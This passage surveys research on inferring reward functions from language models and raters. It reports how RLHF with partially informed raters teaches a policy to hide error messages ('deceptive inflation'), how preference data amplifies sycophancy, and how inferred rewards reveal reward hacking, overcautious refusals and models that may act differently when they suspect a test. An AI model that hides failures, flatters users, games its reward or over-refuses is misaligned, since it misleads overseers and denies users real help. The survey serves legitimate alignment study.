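The formula gives the reward function under which the trained model would be exactly optimal. This is a weak claim, because such a function exists for any two models that give every answer some probability. If an engineer accidentally fine-tuned a model on a file full of misspelt names, the formula would assign a high reward to misspelling them, though nobody wanted that. The formula's reward resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, which explains any behaviour as the pursuit of exactly that behaviour. The reward matches the raters'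 preferences only if the training optimised those preferences and came close to the optimum. Even then, it includes the raters' mistakes. For prompts unlike any the raters saw, it depends on how the network happened to generalise.

The prompt-only term makes no difference when users choose their prompts freely, but it matters in a long conversation, where each answer influences what the user asks next. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt contain no information about which prompts it would be good for a user to end up asking, so training on them does not discourage a model from steering its user towards easy requests.

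### Raters who see only part of what happened

A language model that works as an agent may take hundreds of steps on a user's computer, of which the rater sees a summary. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF then teaches. In their model, the rater sees an observation o, forms a belief B(s | o) about what really happened, s, and compares expected rewards:

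P(o preferred to o′) = σ( β [ Σ_s B(s | o) G(s) − Σ_s B(s | o′) G(s) ] )

G(s) is the total reward of the sequence of events s, and β is again an inverse temperature. Ordinary RLHF leaves out the rater's belief, so it trains the model to do what looks good to the rater.

In one of their examples, a program is supposed to install two software packages, and the rater reads only the log. The program can add a command that suppresses error messages. Suppose, for simplicity, that the second package installs correctly half of the time. Success is worth 6, not trying 0, a failure with a visible error −4, and a hidden failure −5 because it is harder to repair. If the log does not mention the second package, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the program never tried, and so values the log at −0.5.

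| What the program does | True value | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Tries, and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.5 |

Training on these ratings teaches the program to hide its errors. Being honest about them would score better only if the rater thought there was a more than 80% chance of a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the policy gets better ratings and makes the rater overestimate it more. The opposite problem, overjustification, occurs when a policy sacrifices real value to stop the rater underestimating it. If a successful installation normally leaves no message and the rater is too suspicious of silence, the policy learns to fill the log with details the rater doesn't want. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how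 much they did last week, leaving no time to plan the week ahead.

Lang and colleagues proved that a policy that is best by the ratings but not in truth must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to one that is best in truth but not by the ratings. The theorem, which also covers DPO, assumes that events fully determine what the rater sees. It also assumes Boltzmann-rational raters, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic.

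A learner that knew the rater's beliefs could sometimes correct for part of this. In the installation example, a successful log looks the same whether or not the program suppressed errors. The learner can therefore infer only the average value of the two cases from the ratings, and a reward function that strongly favours suppressing errors can fit them perfectly. In four small tests with a simulated rater, ordinary RLHF missed the best policy every time. A version with the correct belief model found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. They also proved that when no such ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred rewards. Designers would still need a fairly accurate account of what raters believe about events they cannot see, and those beliefs differ from person to person.

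### Flattery

Raters can also misjudge answers they see in full. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence that sycophancy comes partly from the ratings. An analysis of comparisons collected by Anthropic found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People and reward models sometimes ranked a well-written flattering answer above a correct one.

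A study of 11 language models covered by the same review found that the models protected users' self-image more than people did, by 45 percentage points on average. In 48% of cases, they supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. The study also found that preference datasets reward this kind of flattery.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how a bias in the comparisons becomes a bias in the reward and then a larger one in behaviour. The policy formula behind DPO shows how large the last step can be. Suppose the reference model flatters in 20% of its answers, and that the hurried raters' 60–40 preference gives every flattering answer a reward 0.41 higher than the rest. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.41/β):

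| β | Odds multiplied by | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 20% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 1.5¹⁰ = 57.7 | 94% |

With a weak penalty, a modest bias among raters becomes nearly universal in the model's answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that, in general, the direction of the change depends on the covariance between agreement and learned reward among the reference model's answers. Flattery increases, at least at first, if flattering answers score higher on average. Training on biased judgements had a similarly large effect in the experiment by Horter and colleagues.

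These calculations show that ratings can cause flattery, but not how much they cause in practice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational and often unclear about whether the learned reward or the optimisation algorithm is responsible. One study found sycophancy in models before any training on ratings, though a later test did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage. Another study compared 17 models and concluded that alignment training increases sycophancy, while larger models and those trained in reasoning resist it better. So better raters would probably help, but some flattery may come from the text that models first learn from.

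*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* adds that a rater's judgements can shift with the rater's state. A reward model can learn this bias too, and because the bias need not involve agreement, checks designed to detect flattery could miss it.

### Learning from demonstrations

People can also show a language model what they want by writing good answers themselves. Hao Sun and Mihaela van der Schaar survey language-model training from the standpoint of IRL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). Their 2024 workshop paper, *Inverse-RLignment*, details how to learn from demonstrations. It treats writing as a decision process in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a word or part of a word. The transition function is known exactly, since it only appends the new piece, but the reward function is missing.

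Ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations trains a model to copy the demonstrator's choice at each step. Sun and van der Schaar show that this amounts to minimising the divergence D(demonstrator ‖ model), which heavily penalises the model for giving a low probability to anything the demonstrator wrote. The model therefore spreads its probability over everything in the demonstrations. This can be undesirable. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people hold, which a model should be able to recognise but should not repeat in half of its answers on the subject.

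Minimising D(model ‖ demonstrator) instead makes the model concentrate on the demonstrator's most typical answers. The difficulty is that nobody knows the probability with which a human expert would have written a given text. One solution is to train another network to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own answers, and to use its verdict as the reward. If that network were perfect, the reward would be

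r(x, y) = log( d(y | x) / π(y | x) )

where d is the demonstrator's policy. This is a log ratio of two policies, as in DPO, and it has the same weakness. It rewards any difference between the demonstrator and the model, whether or not it has to do with quality. If the experts write "colour" and the model writes "color", British spelling earns a reward.

Sun and van der Schaar address this by first fine-tuning the model on the demonstrations, then training the network to distinguish the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. Because the two models are similar, their answers have fewer irrelevant differences. They report good results on Anthropic's data for helpful and harmless answers. But the inferred reward still favours whatever the demonstrations changed in the model, including any bad habits it picked up from the experts.

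Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose separating the reward function from the language model altogether. They argue that RLHF and DPO tie safety training to one particular model, so developers cannot easily correct it or reuse it in the next model. They would instead learn a reward function directly from expert data, scoring situations by how well they match that data. Automated testers would then search the function for errors, people would approve corrections, and further tests would check that each correction had not broken anything else. For language, they plan to learn features of good text from a fixed collection and attach rewards to those features.

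This proposal was published in a conference track for "Blue Sky Ideas", and no experiments test its language-model part. It illustrates the idea with a toy world in which the reward function wrongly extends to an area without expert data, and a correction removes the error. A reward function that people could inspect and edit would be useful. However, output can resemble expert data without serving the experts' goals, and reviewers would have to recognise a mistake before they could correct it.

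### Inferring what a model was trained to do

Researchers can also apply IRL to language models themselves, inferring a reward function from a trained model's answers. This could reveal unintended side effects of training. Unlike in studies of people, researchers can choose the reward function they train the model on and compare it with the inferred one.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. They then tried to recover that reward:

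1. Pair non-toxic answers from the trained model with toxic answers from the original one.
2. Fit a score to the original network's internal representation of each text, so that the non-toxic answer scores higher. Getting a pair the wrong way round costs twice as much as getting it right earns.
3. Test whether the score separates toxic from non-toxic sentences that people have labelled.

The inferred rewards classified 84% of the test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, where guessing would get 50%. Joselowitz and colleagues also used the rewards to train new models. For the smaller model, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. The larger model is a weaker test because even the original reward had only reduced this probability from 23.7% to 22.2%.

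The method saved a reward function after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these functions classified text about equally well, but some mainly punished toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength, because each version might reflect a different human preference. That seems too generous, because a single classifier had trained the model. The variety shows how little the model's answers constrained the reward function and does not reflect differences between people.

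### When many rewards fit

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to reduce this ambiguity by concentrating on the pairs that the inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. The F1 score in the table measures how well each reward classified texts. It combines two kinds of error and has a maximum of 1. The distance from the true reward is a version of the STARC distance that runs from 0 to 2.

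| Method | F1 score | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Standard, maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| New method, errors found with true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| New method, errors found without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The version that classified best was the furthest from the true reward. Patel and colleagues write that it was the closest, but their table shows the reverse. They also prove that demanding a wider margin on difficult pairs leaves fewer reward functions to choose from, but the remaining ones are not necessarily closer to the truth. If two answers are almost equally good, requiring a large difference between them rules out the correct reward function. The method reduced the distance only when it had the true labels, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have.

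A reward function can classify texts well and still be a poor training goal, because classification tests only which of two existing texts ranks higher. Suppose one reward function penalises toxicity, and another does the same but also gives a large bonus to meaningless fragments. If the test contains no fragments, both get the same accuracy, but a model trained on the second will write fragments.

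*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. The researchers inferred a probability distribution over reward functions and narrowed it in five rounds, each with new data. When they trained a model on the average reward after the first round, it avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the average reward from later rounds, its answers were fluent and its toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward. Measuring accuracy would not have done much to reveal the first-round problem, since in a separate comparison, inference in a single round predicted 76.0% of pairs correctly and inference in five rounds 75.2%, although the five-round distribution was far narrower.

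The distribution also shows where the inferred reward is uncertain. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, this uncertainty distinguished the affected answers from normal ones much better than a toxicity score did. An auditor could use it to see where not to trust the inferred reward. But low uncertainty doesn't prove that the inferred reward is correct. Bou and colleagues consider only reward functions that are weighted sums of fixed text features, and a learner with too restricted a set of candidates can become very confident in a wrong one.

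In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) recover several different rewards more accurately than anyone else has so far. They show a network one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and train it to pick out the trained model's answer. The same formula as in DPO then converts the network's scores into an estimate of the reward. For five known reward models, the reconstructed reward ranked 84–88% of pairs in the same order as the true one, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. New models trained on the reconstructed rewards were almost as good as models trained on the true ones, winning 46–49% of direct comparisons.

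Beigi and colleagues claim only that their inferred reward function explains how training changed the model, not that it is the only correct one. This claim is easier to test when the training reward is known. But if the inferred reward differs from it, either the method may have failed or the model may have learned something other than what its trainers rewarded. All these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Every method also relies on sampled answers, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently outside the test.

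Even an imperfect reconstruction of the reward can help to repair a model. Beigi and colleagues split the inferred reward into many small features and looked for those that were unusually active in examples of reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward without doing the task well. For a model that wrote overlong answers, they found 22 such features, including repetition, needless caveats and padding with lists. For an overcautious model, penalising the suspect features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the model still refused harmful ones. However, the method needed roughly 100 to 500 examples that somebody had already labelled as reward hacking, so it depends on those labels to identify which parts of the reward are mistakes.
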